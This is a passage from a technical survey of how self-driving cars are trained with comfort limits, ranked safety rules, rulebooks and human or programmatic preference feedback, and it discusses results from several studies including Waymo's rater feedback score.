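The limits consist of five numbers: the strongest permitted acceleration, braking and lateral acceleration, and the highest jerk in each direction. Rothenhäusler and colleagues take them from earlier work by Bae and colleagues. A "normal" profile reflects what seated passengers accept, and an "aggressive" profile reflects the extremes of human driving. At every step, the program turns the limits into a set of allowed actions:

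1. It calculates which longitudinal accelerations are possible next. With a jerk limit of 4 m/s³, for example, a cruising car can brake at no more than 0.4 m/s² one step later.
2. It calculates the range of lateral accelerations in the same way. For a given steering angle, lateral acceleration grows with the square of the speed, so a car at double the speed can steer only about a quarter as far.
3. It tries 17 steering rates and works out, for each one, which accelerations keep the car within all the limits.
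4. It looks for the largest rectangle in which every combination of steering rate and acceleration is allowed. This leaves out some allowed combinations but never includes a forbidden one.
5. It spreads the 91 actions over the rectangle. The outermost actions lie on its edges, and the middle one repeats the car's last action if the limits permit that.

The same action can therefore produce different movements at different moments, so the policy also receives the rectangle's edges as input. A simpler method, clipping, keeps the original 91 actions and moves each forbidden one to the nearest edge. At high speed, many steering commands become the same one, which makes fine steering difficult.

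Rothenhäusler and colleagues trained each version three times and tested it on 10,000 scenes of about nine seconds:

| Limits | Method | Reached the goal | Collided | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | original actions | 98.74% | 0.48% | 0.25% |
| Aggressive | rectangle | 96.89% | 1.65% | 0.71% |
| Aggressive | clipping | 96.77% | 1.68% | 0.80% |
| Normal | rectangle | 92.73% | 2.27% | 1.15% |
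| Normal | clipping | 92.51% | 2.12% | 1.22% |

Both methods almost eliminated violations of the limits. The rectangle did slightly better than clipping on most measures, but it led to more collisions under the normal profile.

With the limits, collisions more than tripled under the aggressive profile and were almost five times as frequent under the normal profile. Rothenhäusler and colleagues still conclude that the limits reduce performance only slightly, since fewer than two more cars in every hundred missed their goal under the aggressive profile. Some of the increase in collisions is misleading, because the cars without limits avoided crashes with movements implausible for a real car. A fairer baseline would be a car limited only by its brakes and tyres, which the experiment did not include.

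### Comfort limits in an emergency

A real car would sometimes have to exceed a comfort limit. Motional, a robotaxi company, notes that braking fast and hard can be the safest response when another vehicle stops suddenly.

Suppose a car is travelling at 15 m/s and a person steps onto the road 25 metres ahead. If the car brakes at 7.5 m/s², it stops after 15 metres. If a comfort limit restricts braking to 3 m/s², the car hits the person at 8.7 m/s (31 km/h), even if it brakes at that limit from the first instant. A limit on jerk makes the collision worse, because the braking has to build up gradually.

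Rothenhäusler and colleagues acknowledge that comfort limits make it harder to avoid crashes. They answer that the profile is adjustable and that the aggressive one lets the car do everything a human driver normally would. Operators could choose an even looser profile, but it would also permit harsher driving when there is no emergency.

A penalty for hard braking allows an emergency stop as long as the penalty for a collision is larger. Rothenhäusler and colleagues see limits and rewards as complementary, with limits excluding unacceptable movements and a reward shaping the driving style within those limits. Engineers can also rank comfort below every other requirement, so that it never outweighs avoiding a collision.

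### Reading brain signals instead of asking

Engineers choose the features used in both penalties and limits. A reward model learned from people could include things that nobody thought to measure, but people need a lot of time to compare clips. In *Neuro-Cognitive Reward Modeling for Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Control*, Zhuang, Chang and colleagues (2026) tried to learn from people's brain activity while they drove, without asking them anything.

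The study had 32 participants, who wore a virtual-reality headset and 64 scalp electrodes and drove with a steering wheel and pedals. In the main task, they followed a car that braked at unpredictable moments. The analysis covers 20 of them, because the others felt motion sick or didn't engage enough with the task.

The signal is a peak in voltage about 300 to 500 milliseconds after a surprising event. Zhuang and colleagues turned it into a reward in three steps:

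1. They sorted the braking events into those followed by a strong peak and those followed by a weak one, with about half in each group.
2. They trained a neural network to predict from images of the road whether a strong peak would follow. It was right 82% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.
3. They trained a simulated car with a reward that subtracts the predicted probability of a strong peak at each step. The reward also subtracts 100 for a collision and 1 for standing still, and encourages a suitable gap to the car ahead.

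Nobody has to wear electrodes while the car learns, because the network predicts the signal from the images.

For comparison, three people judged 2,000 pairs of two-second clips, which took about ten hours. Zhuang and colleagues then trained a reward model on these judgments with the Bradley–Terry formula. The table shows driving scores out of 100, which combine the share of the route completed with deductions for collisions. Each figure is the average score of five trained cars, shown with the spread between them.

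| Training | Emergency braking | Left turn |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 16 ± 19 | 45 ± 19 |
| Reward model from clips | 66 ± 39 | 49 ± 28 |
| Reward from brain signals | 79 ± 31 | 57 ± 10 |

The brain signals gave the best results in both tasks, but the results vary so much that the advantage over the clips could be due to chance. The brain signals did not obviously save human time either. Each participant drove four sessions of about six minutes for the braking task, a total of eight hours for the 20 people in the analysis. This excludes the time spent fitting electrodes and the sessions of the 12 people whose data the researchers discarded. The network is also specific to one kind of traffic situation, so other situations would require new recordings.

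This signal probably does not measure passengers' discomfort. The peak reflects surprise and mental effort, and the participants were driving. The peak was much weaker in a control condition closer to being a passenger, where participants only steered while an automated system accelerated and braked. The network's only input is images of the road, so it cannot learn how a stop feels. The driving score also does not measure comfort.

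## Putting safety before progress and comfort

Comfort limits can prevent an emergency stop, and anything worth more points overrides a comfort penalty. Engineers can avoid both problems by ranking safety first, the target (such as reaching the destination) second, and comfort last.

### What a weighted sum will trade

In a weighted sum, a large enough gain in one feature can offset a loss in any other. In the 10 km trip example, even with a crash penalty of 10 million points, the car's gains equalled its expected penalty at one crash per million kilometres. A larger penalty increases the progress needed to offset a given risk of crashing, but some amount of progress is always enough.

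An ordering compares two drives on safety first, on progress only if they are equally safe, and on comfort only if they also tie on progress. No gain on a lower priority can make up for a loss on a higher one. Taken literally, this would keep the car parked, because every drive carries some risk and progress would never count. Engineers therefore usually treat safety as a yes-or-no condition, such as "the car touched nothing", so that many drives tie on it.

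If the outcome of each drive is certain, a large enough penalty has the same effect as an ordering. Lin and Brown (2026), in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, prove how large it has to be. Suppose a drive has L steps, and the rewards for everything except safety lie between −M and M at each step. A safe drive then returns at least −LM. An unsafe drive returns at most LM minus the penalty K for a single unsafe step. The safe drive always wins if

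K > 2LM

For a ten-second drive with ten steps a second and rewards between −1 and 1, the penalty K for an unsafe step has to exceed 200. If outcomes are uncertain, gains in progress or comfort can again outweigh safety, because a 1% chance of one unsafe step lowers the expected total reward by only about 2 points when K is near 200.

### From requirements to a reward

Berducci, Aguilar and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical Potential-based Reward Shaping from Task Specifications*, turned an ordering into a reward function. In their main example, a car drives round a track between walls. The engineer writes each requirement as a condition with a keyword:

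- "Ensure" marks a safety requirement. The car must never touch a wall.
- "Achieve" marks the target, which is to complete a lap. Each task has exactly one target.
- "Encourage" marks comfort. The car should stay near the centre, keep above a minimum speed and below a maximum speed, steer gently and avoid sudden changes in its commands.

The keyword fixes the rank, so the engineer doesn't have to choose weights. In every state, each requirement gets a score between 0 and 1. The safety score S is either 1 or 0. The target score T and the five comfort scores C₁ to C₅ fall gradually as the car gets further from meeting the condition. For the lap, T is in effect the share of the track that the car has covered. A formula combines the scores into a potential, which measures how promising a state is:

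Ψ = S + S·T + S·T·(C₁ + C₂ + C₃ + C₄ + C₅)

The formula multiplies each score by the scores of everything ranked above it. A car that has hit the wall has a potential of 0, however smoothly it was driving. A car halfway round the track with perfect comfort scores has a potential of 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 × 5 = 4.

The ranking of the target above comfort is weaker. Suppose a car has covered 90% of the lap but its comfort scores add up to only 1. Its potential is 1 + 0.9 + 0.9 × 1 = 2.8, lower than that of the comfortable car halfway round. Comfort also counts for more as the lap goes on, so the same jolt lowers the potential nine times as much at 90% of the lap as at 10%.

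The reward for each step is

r = (1 if the target is met, otherwise 0) + Ψ(next state) − Ψ(current state)

This follows the safe form of shaping that Ng, Harada and Russell described, and Berducci and colleagues conclude that it leaves the best policies unchanged. That protects the target but works less well for comfort. Without discounting, the changes along the way cancel out, as they did for the car that left the centre of its lane and returned. A rough drive that ends smoothly therefore gets the same return as one that is smooth throughout.

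In training, however, they used a discount factor of 0.99, and the formula doesn't discount the next state's potential, so the terms no longer cancel exactly. Each state along the way adds about 1% of its potential to the return, with later states counting for less. This gives the car a lasting incentive to drive comfortably, but the proof no longer applies exactly.

### Driving with and without comfort rules

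Berducci and colleagues trained cars in simulation to drive on the track and, in a second task, to follow another car at a comfortable distance. They compared the ordering with a reward that experts had written for each task and with two weighted sums. One sum weighted all requirements equally, and the other gave safety the largest weight and comfort the smallest. Each trained policy drove 50 random episodes.

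| Reward | Track: no crash | Track: no crash and lap completed | Following: no crash | Following: no crash and task completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by experts | 74% | 74% | 97% | 97% |
| Equal weights | 99% | 69% | 74% | 73% |
| Decreasing weights | 96% | 75% | 82% | 81% |
| Ordering | 97% | 73% | 100% | 99% |

On the track, the weighted sums did about as well as the ordering. In the following task, the ordering clearly beat them but was only slightly better than the experts' reward. Its advantage was largest in a task without cars, where a simulated two-legged robot had to cross ground with holes and obstacles. The robot succeeded 85% of the time with the ordering, 29% with the experts' reward and 3% with either weighted sum. So the main benefit seems to be that the same method works for different tasks without new weights. Even with safety ranked first, 3% of the drives on the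 track ended in a crash.

The researchers also trained cars without the comfort rules. The table shows the share of steps on which the cars met each rule.

| Task | Comfort rule | Trained with the rules | Trained without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Track | Near the centre | 39% | 33% |
| Track | Above the minimum speed | 48% | 89% |
| Track | Below the maximum speed | 99% | 36% |
| Track | Gentle steering | 27% | 8% |
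| Track | Smooth commands | 70% | 32% |
| Following | Not too close | 55% | 85% |
| Following | Not too far behind | 90% | 61% |
| Following | Gentle steering | 23% | 15% |
| Following | Smooth commands | 78% | 41% |

Berducci and colleagues conclude that the comfort rules helped in all tasks. The rules made steering and commands smoother, although the steering was still outside the comfortable range most of the time. But the cars on the track were too slow about half the time, and the cars in the following task were too close to the leader on 45% of steps instead of 15%.

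Without the rules, the cars on the track mostly drove above the maximum speed, so they were rarely too slow. With the rules, they slowed down and often fell below the minimum. The formula allows this because, within the lowest rank, it is again a weighted sum of the comfort scores, so smoother steering can offset a gap that is too small. An engineer who considers that gap a matter of safety could mark the rule with "ensure", which would put it above both the lap and the other comfort rules.

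Policies trained with the ordering also drove model race cars on real tracks in a laboratory. The evidence is a video demonstration, without success rates.

### Rulebooks

Public roads have many more rules than the track. Andrea Censi and colleagues introduced rulebooks in 2019 to organise them. Berducci and colleagues cite this work for the estimate that a self-driving car has to consider more than 200 rules. Each rule in a rulebook gives a whole trajectory a score, which is 0 if the trajectory obeys the rule and grows with the size of the violation. The rulebook also specifies which rules have priority over which others.

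Trajectory X is at least as good as trajectory Y if, for every rule that X violates more than Y, there is a higher-ranked rule that Y violates more than X. For example, suppose a car is behind a cyclist on a road with a solid centre line. The table lists three rules, from highest to lowest rank, and the violations for three possible trajectories.

| Rule | Stay behind | Cross the line to pass | Squeeze past |
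|---|---|---|---|
| Keep 1.5 m from the cyclist | 0 | 0 | 0.9 m too close |
| Stay on your side of the line | 0 | 1 m over | 0 |
| Arrive on time | 60 s late | 0 | 0 |

The rulebook ranks staying behind first, crossing the line second and squeezing past last. This ranking would be the same even if squeezing past fell short of the required distance by only a centimetre and saved an hour.

An engineer doesn't have to rank every pair of rules. If the rules about the line and the arrival time are unranked relative to each other, the rulebook still ranks squeezing past last, but it doesn't determine whether the car should stay behind or cross the line. The engineer can rank these two rules later without reversing any comparison the rulebook already makes.

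Bassam Helou and colleagues compared a rulebook with human judgement in The Reasonable Crowd, a dataset they published in 2021. It contains 92 traffic scenarios, each with several ways of driving through it. Multiple annotators chose between two of these drives at a time. The researchers scored every drive on 14 expert-designed rules, then tested how well different models predicted the annotators' choices from these scores. One model was a rulebook written independently of the data. The others, including decision trees and logistic regression, were fitted to the choices. Logistic regression is close to a weighted sum with fitted weights.

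The models predicted the choices with high accuracy using only the 14 rules. The rulebook was less accurate than the best trained models, but Helou and colleagues considered this acceptable because people can read a rulebook and see why it ranks one drive above another. The rulebook also had a harder task, because the other models had learned from the annotators' answers. The choices also indicated rules that the rulebook lacked and other possible improvements.

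This is reasonable evidence that a ranking written in advance can match people's choices fairly well, but weaker evidence that people want a strict ordering. If one drive is better on every rule, a rulebook and a weighted sum both rank it higher. Their rankings differ only when one drive is slightly worse on an important rule and much better on the others, so a test of strict priorities would need many pairs of that kind.

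### Sensible exceptions

People can also object that a strict ordering forbids sensible exceptions. If staying on its side of the line outranks arriving on time, a car behind a broken-down van waits for ever. A human driver would check for oncoming traffic and go round. With a weighted sum, the penalty for the delay grows until it exceeds the penalty for crossing the line, so the car eventually goes round too.

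One reply is to write the exception into the rule. Crossing the line could count as a violation only if the lane ahead is clear or another car is coming. This works well for blocked lanes, which are easy to foresee, but the list of exceptions may become very long.

Engineers can also build tolerances into the rules. If a distance of 1.4 m from the cyclist counts as no violation, then drives at 1.4 m and 1.5 m tie on that rule, and their ranking depends on the lower-ranked rules. This prevents a trivial difference in safety from overriding a large difference in everything else.

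Rulebooks also allow engineers to merge several rules into one, for example by taking a weighted sum of their violations. Merging the rules about the line and the arrival time would let the car cross the line to pass the van once the delay was long enough. This reintroduces a trade-off between lateness and crossing the line, but avoiding a collision would still take priority over both.

These replies answer the objection for most traffic rules. They answer it less fully for physical danger, because a car can't drive without some risk of a collision. Somebody has to decide how much risk to treat as zero, and that threshold is as hard to specify as a weight.

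### Asking about safety separately

In all these methods, an engineer writes the safety rules. A program could instead learn them from people's judgements of clips, but clips of dangerous events are rare in ordinary driving. If one clip in 10,000 shows a crash, 1,000 comparisons of two clips each have only an 18% chance of including one. A car also shouldn't have to crash for the program to learn that people reject crashes.

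Even when there are enough dangerous clips, asking only which clip a person prefers can mix up two judgements. A person who prefers the slower of two drives may think the faster one is dangerous or may just dislike it. Gong, Varakantham and Kumar (2026), in *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback*, therefore have people choose the clip that does the task better and separately label each clip as safe or unsafe.

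The method, PreSa, trains a policy directly from these answers, without a reward model. It starts with a reference policy that imitates all the recorded clips. The score of a clip then measures how much more likely the new policy is than the reference policy to take the clip's actions:

score = β · Σ log(π(a|s) / π_ref(a|s))

Here π is the new policy, π_ref is the reference policy, and β sets the scale. The policy's probability that the clip is safe is a logistic function of the clip's score minus the average score. Training fits the policy to the people's choices while requiring the average probability of the correct safety label to reach a threshold, such as 0.95. While that average probability is below the threshold, the program increases the weight on the safety labels. This sets the weight automatically, but someone still has to choose the threshold. Because the requirement applies to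 an average, the policy can meet it and still misclassify some clips.

In the main tests, a program labeled 10,000 pairs of clips per task using known rewards and costs. Across nine simulated driving tasks, PreSa's average cost was 0.51, where anything below 1 counts as safe. The average was 1.25 for a version of Safe RLHF, a method developed for language models that trains separate models of reward and danger. PreSa earned slightly less task reward, 0.32 compared with 0.37.

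Gong and colleagues also collected feedback from people for two tasks in a driving simulator. For comparison, they trained a policy on people's overall preferences, which combined task performance and safety in one answer. People then judged the resulting drives without knowing which method had produced them.

| Method | Safe drives, intersection | Safe drives, U-turn |
|---|---|---|
| PreSa, with separate answers | 87% | 83% |
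| Overall preferences | 80% | 73% |
| Safe RLHF | 70% | 55% |

Separate answers gave the best results, including in how well the cars completed the tasks, though about one drive in seven was still unsafe. The evaluation used only ten drives per method, across three training runs. If that means 30 drives in total, separate answers produced only two or three more safe drives per task than overall preferences.

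The method also learned from many unsafe clips. In the four benchmark tasks for which the researchers counted the labels, 35% to 83% of the clips were unsafe. When they removed every pair in which the preferred clip or both clips were unsafe, the average cost over eight tasks rose from 0.81 to 1.77. Comparisons involving unsafe clips were evidently useful, but normal traffic would provide few of them.

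### What different people agree on

Lin and Brown try to learn about safety without asking people about it. When people with different goals compare clips, their answers differ because of those goals, but they presumably all reject the same dangers. For example, one passenger may want to go fast and another slowly, but neither wants to drive into a wall. The preferences they share could then make a new task safer, even if that task's reward function leaves safety out.

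The simplest way to use these answers is to fit one reward model to all of them and add it to the reward for the new task:

combined reward = (1 − ω) · task reward + ω · learned reward

This is a weighted sum, and its results depended strongly on ω. With a low ω, the agents did the new task well but often behaved dangerously. A high ω kept them safe, but when one group had supplied most of the answers, the agents did well only in tasks that matched that group's goals.

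Lin and Brown therefore combine behaviours instead of rewards. Their program first groups the answers by the goals they seem to reflect and learns a policy, or skill, for each group. A second policy then learns from the task reward alone which skill to use in each state of the new task. Since people rejected the dangers whatever their goal, each skill should avoid them, and so should a combination of skills.

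The experiments used six simulated environments in which agents had to avoid forbidden areas or obey speed limits. In the table, task reward is scaled so that 1 matches the result of a method given the true safety rule, and danger is scaled so that 1 matches the result of training on the task reward alone.

| Training | Task reward | Danger |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward alone | 1.46 | 1.00 |
| Weighted sum with ω = 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.05 |
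| Combined skills, two versions | 0.92 and 0.93 | 0.02 and 0.03 |
| True safety rule known | 1.00 | 0.01 |

Combining skills was better on average than the weighted sum, although in two of the six environments the weighted sum earned more reward with no violations. The difference was larger when one group supplied ten times as many answers as the others, because the weighted sum then did clearly worse while the results of the combined skills hardly changed.

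A program generated all the answers in these tests from known rewards, and every simulated user had the same idea of safety. When Lin and Brown flipped some of the answers at random, the agents became less safe. Real passengers probably disagree about safety in more systematic ways, for example about what distance is too close. Some of the recordings came from agents trained to ignore safety, so dangerous clips were again easy to find.

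### Crashing in a learned simulator

A person can produce dangerous clips without danger by driving in a simulator. Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, use a simulator that a program has learned from recordings, so nobody has to write down how the car and the road behave. Their method has four steps:

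1. A neural network learns from recorded drives to predict the next image after each action.
2. A person drives in this learned simulator for a few minutes and deliberately makes mistakes as well as driving properly.
3. The person compares pairs of clips from these drives and gives a reason for each choice. The program fits a reward model to the answers.
4. The car tries out many sequences of actions in the learned simulator, picks the one with the highest predicted return, carries out its first few actions and plans again.

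The reason for an answer, called a justification, determines how strongly the answer counts. In the simplest version, the person judges whether each clip is safe. If only one is safe, it wins with a label of 1. If both are safe, the person picks the better one, which gets a label such as 0.75. If neither is safe, they tie.

The label is the probability that the reward model should assign to the person's choice. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a probability of 0.75 corresponds to a difference of 1.1 between the two returns. No finite difference gives a probability of 1, so training with that label keeps increasing the difference. These reasons set the strength of the preference, whereas the typed reasons for the robot Pepper marked the moments that mattered.

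When several kinds of danger occur, the most severe one determines the label's weight. The test environment was a racing game seen from above, with grass, potholes and other cars. If a car drives over a pothole and also hits another car, the person gives the collision as the reason, and the label takes the weight for collisions. This ranks the dangers, but the reward model turns the ranking back into numbers that add up over a drive. Kazantzidis and colleagues present a theorem that the reward model puts safety first. Their argument shows that answers about safety have more influence on the model during training, but it doesn't guarantee that a safe drive always gets the higher return.

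Real users gave the feedback. Letting them drive in the learned simulator took much less computing time than having a program search for informative clips. Adding safety reasons made the cars significantly safer or reduced the particular danger the user cared about, but sometimes worsened performance or another kind of safety.

The simulator can only predict a collision properly if the recordings contain something similar. Kazantzidis and colleagues recommend including past failures or staged ones, such as a vehicle that gently stops against a foam barrier. Training a real car would therefore still require some examples of danger, but the person giving feedback would not have to put anyone at risk to produce more.

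### Taking over before the crash

A supervisor who can take the wheel corrects the car just before a danger occurs. Most methods learn from the correction only in the state where the supervisor made it, so the car may repeat the mistake a moment later. *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) extends each correction to states that the car has not reached.

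Suppose a car is driving straight towards a barrier. A program predicts where the car will be over the next few steps if it keeps going straight, and shows this path on a screen. The supervisor sees that the path ends in the barrier and steers left. The program records that steering left was better than going straight in the current state, and adds the same comparison for each of the next L predicted states. With L = 4, a single intervention gives five comparisons, and the car never comes near the barrier.

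For each comparison, training minimises

loss = −log σ(β · log π(a⁺|s) − β · log π(a⁻|s))

where a⁺ is the supervisor's action, a⁻ is the car's action, σ is the logistic function and β sets the scale. The loss falls as the supervisor's action becomes more likely relative to the car's. The policy also learns to imitate the supervisor's driving directly. As with PreSa, the result is a policy and not a reward function.

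The method assumes that the same correction would be right in all L predicted states. A slight turn to the left may be enough 20 metres from the barrier but far too little at 5 metres. A small L leaves out the most dangerous states, while a large L fills the data with corrections that are wrong for the later states. Cai and colleagues proved a bound on how much worse the policy can be than the supervisor, and the bound includes both errors.

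They tested the method on simulated driving and robot-arm tasks, with trained neural networks as supervisors in some experiments and people in others. It learned faster and needed fewer demonstrations than an earlier method based on interventions. The supervisor still has to watch the car during training, but the predicted path makes it easier to see when to step in.

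## Human judgements in the training of recent driving systems

A supervisor who takes the wheel is judging the car. In some other recent driving papers, however, the "preferences" all came from a program that applied written rules. This matters most for comfort and style, because such a program can assess only what its rules cover.

People did the judging in three of the five works below. In *Uni-RLHF* (Yuan, Hao and colleagues, 2024), crowd workers compared clips of simulated drives. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) presents a dataset from the robotaxi company Waymo, for which trained raters scored possible trajectories. In *The Ethical Decision Head* (Mbrice, Ali and colleagues, 2026), two people compared responses to unavoidable collisions. A program produced all the preferences in *DriveDPO* (Shang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) and *Efficient Multi-Modal Planning with Reward-Guided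 Preference Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026).

| Work | Judge | Amount of feedback | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | Crowd workers with written priorities | About 100 workers for 30 tasks, three of them driving | Simulated drives |
| Xu and colleagues | Trained raters with a points scheme | Three rated trajectories for each of 479 published scenes, plus hidden ratings for the test | Planned trajectories in recorded scenes |
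| Mbrice and colleagues | Two raters | Comparisons based on 200 written scenarios | Agreement with a written rule |
| Shang and colleagues | Written rules and closeness to a recorded human drive | No new human judgements | Recorded scenes and simulated drives |
| Chen and colleagues | Written rules and closeness to a recorded human drive | No new human judgements | Recorded scenes |

### Crowd workers with written priorities

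Yuan and colleagues used three tasks in the SMARTS driving simulator. In the first, a car drives along a three-lane road. In the second, other cars on the same kind of road cut in or brake suddenly. In the third, the car turns left at an intersection. They fitted a reward model to the workers' comparisons with the Bradley–Terry formula and used it to score 1,000 recorded drives. The policy then learned from these recordings alone.

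The researchers trained two other sets of policies on the same recordings. One set used a reward function they wrote and revised several times. The other used a reward model fitted to the answers of a scripted teacher, a program that always prefers the clip with the higher hand-written reward. The table shows the share of successful drives, averaged over three training runs.

| Task | Hand-written reward | Scripted teacher | Crowd workers |
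|---|---|---|---|
| Three-lane road | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| Cars cutting in | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Left turn | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| Average | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.71 |

On average, cars trained on the crowd workers' answers did as well as cars trained on the hand-written reward. They did worse in two of the three tasks, but enough better in the third, a left turn, to bring the averages level. In one recorded left turn, the car trained on the hand-written reward ran into a vehicle waiting ahead of it, while the car trained on the crowd's answers stopped and waited.

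The workers weren't free to prefer whatever they liked. For the two straight-road tasks, their instructions listed rules in descending order of priority:

1. A car that reaches the end beats one that doesn't, and a car that stays on the road without a collision beats one that fails to.
2. If the average speeds differ by more than 3 m/s, the faster car is better.
3. A car that stays in the lane where the destination lies beats one that does not.
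4. If the cars are about equal on speed and on time in the right lane, the worker may call a tie.

This is close to having people apply a rulebook. The researchers also gave the workers five solved examples and discarded the answers of anyone who disagreed too often with the experts. In a check on the left-turn task, these steps raised agreement with the experts to 98%. That is a good result if the aim is to apply the rules consistently, but the method leaves little room for the workers' own views about driving.

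A program could apply most of these rules without people, because the simulator records collisions, speeds and lanes. The scripted teacher instead used the hand-written weighted sum, in which a collision subtracts 40 points and each metre of progress adds one. The experiment therefore can't show whether the crowd's answers beat the scripted teacher's because they came from people or because they followed a ranking.

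Comfort, which the instructions did not mention, hardly changed. A measure that adds the car's jerk to the jerkiness of its turning averaged 3.23 with the crowd's answers and 3.30 with the hand-written reward.

### How Waymo's raters score a trajectory

Many recent driving systems are end-to-end, meaning one model turns camera images directly into a planned trajectory. Waymo's dataset tests these models in rare situations, such as furniture on the road or a cyclist who loses control. It contains 4,021 scenes of 20 seconds each. To estimate how rare these situations are, Xu and colleagues ran their automatic search on recordings of 6.4 million miles of driving. The search kept 0.1% of the miles, and human reviewers kept about a third of that.

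Several trajectories may be reasonable in such a scene, so the researchers had trained raters judge three of them:

1. A rater watches the scene and marks the moment when the critical event is visible and the car has begun to react.
2. A prediction model generates up to 64 possible trajectories for the next five seconds, and a program narrows them down to about a dozen that differ clearly.
3. The rater picks three. At least one has to be a good response, and the others should be different responses that may be worse.
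4. The rater gives each of the three a score from 0 to 10.

Raters start each trajectory at 10 points. They deduct 2 for a problem with safety, the law or reaction time, and 1 for unnecessary braking or inefficient driving. The deductions add up, and raters can take off more when a trajectory has several faults.

The scheme is a weighted sum, so several minor faults can lower a score as much as one major fault. Under the written rules, a trajectory that is unsafe but otherwise faultless keeps 8 points, the same as a safe one that brakes too much and hesitates. Xu and colleagues treat 6 points as the minimum for a safe trajectory, so the unsafe one would count as safe. Raters probably deduct more for a collision, which would usually involve a late reaction as well, but the rules don't guarantee a larger deduction.

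The raters also have information that the car lacked, because their software shows how everyone else in the scene went on to move. They can check each trajectory against those movements. If a child runs towards the road but stops at the kerb, hard braking may look unnecessary afterwards even though it was sensible at the time.

### The rater feedback score

A new model will rarely plan exactly one of the three rated trajectories. The rater feedback score therefore gives it credit for coming close. It compares positions at two moments, 3 and 5 seconds into the plan. For each rated trajectory,

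score = rating × 0.1^max(d − 1, 0)

Here d is the larger of two ratios, one for distance along the road and one for distance to the side. Each is the model's distance from the rated trajectory divided by the permitted distance. At speeds of 11 m/s or more, the permitted distances are 4 metres along the road and 1 metre to the side after 3 seconds, and 7.2 and 1.8 metres after 5 seconds. They shrink at lower speeds, down to half these values.

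A model within the permitted distance of a rated trajectory gets that trajectory's full rating, and a model at twice that distance gets a tenth of it. The score is the best result among the three rated trajectories, averaged over the two moments, with a minimum of 4.

For example, suppose a car is travelling at 12 m/s behind a wobbling cyclist, and the raters gave 10 points to slowing down and staying behind. The model also plans to slow down, but less. Its planned position is 3 metres ahead of the rated one after 3 seconds, which still earns 10 points. After 5 seconds it is 9 metres ahead, so d is 9 / 7.2 = 1.25 and the result is 10 × 0.1^0.25 = 5.6. If neither of the other trajectories gives a higher result, the score is 7.8.

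The permitted distances are large enough that a plan can pass the cyclist 0.9 metres closer than a trajectory rated 10 and still score 10, even though a metre matters there. The minimum score of 4 also hides differences between bad plans. A model gets 4 if it turns right when all three rated trajectories turn left, or if it exactly follows a trajectory the raters gave 2. A good plan that resembles none of the three also gets 4.

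The score also barely measures comfort, because it ignores what happens between the two moments. A car that brakes steadily from 15 m/s at 1.5 m/s², as in Drive A, covers 38.25 metres in 3 seconds and 56.25 metres in 5 seconds. A second car cruises at 15 m/s for 1 second, brakes at 3.4 m/s² for 2 seconds, and then speeds up at 0.75 m/s². It is in almost the same positions at those two times, so both plans get the same score, although most passengers would notice the difference.

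### Models trained for the score

The usual alternative is the average distance between the planned trajectory and the one the car drove in the recording. It penalises a model for passing an obstacle on the left if the recorded car passed on the right. Among 19 models submitted to Waymo's public ranking, this distance was only loosely related to the rater feedback score. WayNet was among the closest to the recorded drives but had one of the lower scores. HMVLM scored near the top, although it was further from the recordings than many of its competitors.

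This shows that the two measures differ, but not that the new one predicts safe driving better. Xu and colleagues also checked whether the score rises with changes that ought to improve a model. Training on the rare scenes raised it from 7.14 to 7.22, adding cameras raised it to 7.30, and letting the model generate several plans raised it to 7.39. The order is as expected, though the increases are small.

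Some teams went on to train their models with reinforcement learning. The table compares three submissions built on the same family of language models.

| Model | Reward in reinforcement learning | Training data | Rater feedback score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | Closeness to the recorded drive | Waymo's dataset and two others | 7.556 |
| HMVLM | No reinforcement learning | Waymo's dataset | 7.736 |
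| Poutine | Rater feedback score | Waymo's dataset and one other | 7.986 |

AutoVLA and Poutine used nearly the same procedure, group relative policy optimisation. The model proposes several trajectories for one scene, a program scores each one, and training makes the trajectories that scored above the group's average more likely. According to Xu and colleagues, both models improved, and Poutine improved more because its reward was the score used in the test.

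Poutine is the clearest example here of a recent driving model trained with human ratings as its reward. But some of its advantage may come from its data or how it reasons about a scene, since HMVLM beat AutoVLA without any reinforcement learning. We should also expect a model trained on the test's own score to do well on the test. As with the average-speed reward that led to a blocked on-ramp, someone would have to check the driving by another measure to know whether it improved as much as the score did.

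Human ratings are also scarce in this dataset. Waymo published ratings for 479 scenes, covering 1,437 trajectories, and withheld the ratings for the test scenes.

### Judging style and hard choices

Derun Li and colleagues published TrajHF in 2025. It uses people's judgements of driving style, whereas Waymo's raters looked for faults. TrajHF starts from a diffusion-based trajectory generator, which turns random noise into a trajectory in many small steps. Different noise gives different trajectories, so the generator can produce both a cautious and a brisk way through the same scene. Group relative policy optimisation then shifts the generator towards trajectories that fit the style judgements.

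Human feedback is well suited to teaching driving style, because two drives can obey every rule and still feel quite different. Shang and colleagues, who are promoting a rival method, object that TrajHF concentrates on style and does not explicitly consider safety. Their concern is still reasonable. In the racing experiments by Muslimani and colleagues, a preference for aggressive driving reduced the learned collision penalty to about zero.

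People's judgements can also conflict with a rule that engineers wanted the car to follow. Mbrice and colleagues wrote 200 scenarios in which a collision is unavoidable and the car can only stay on course, swerve left or swerve right. Their rule was to minimise casualties. A policy trained mainly on the preferences of two raters followed the rule in 42.5% of test scenarios, compared with 90.3% when it was trained without the human feedback. The researchers conclude that the raters rewarded self-sacrifice over saving the most people, and that the policy learned to do the same.

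The evidence for that conclusion is weak, partly because there were only two raters. The trained policy also never swerved left, which was the correct answer in half the scenarios, although it did swerve right. A dislike of swerving would not explain that difference. The researchers' plots suggest that the reward model had overfitted to the raters' answers, so the policy may have failed for technical reasons.

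### Preferences made by a program

Shang and colleagues and Chen and colleagues both start from a weakness of imitation, which is that training based only on distance from the human drive can penalise safe and dangerous plans equally. For example, if a human driver brakes behind a stopping car, a plan that ends 3 metres behind the human's position is usually safe, while one that ends 3 metres ahead may hit the car in front.

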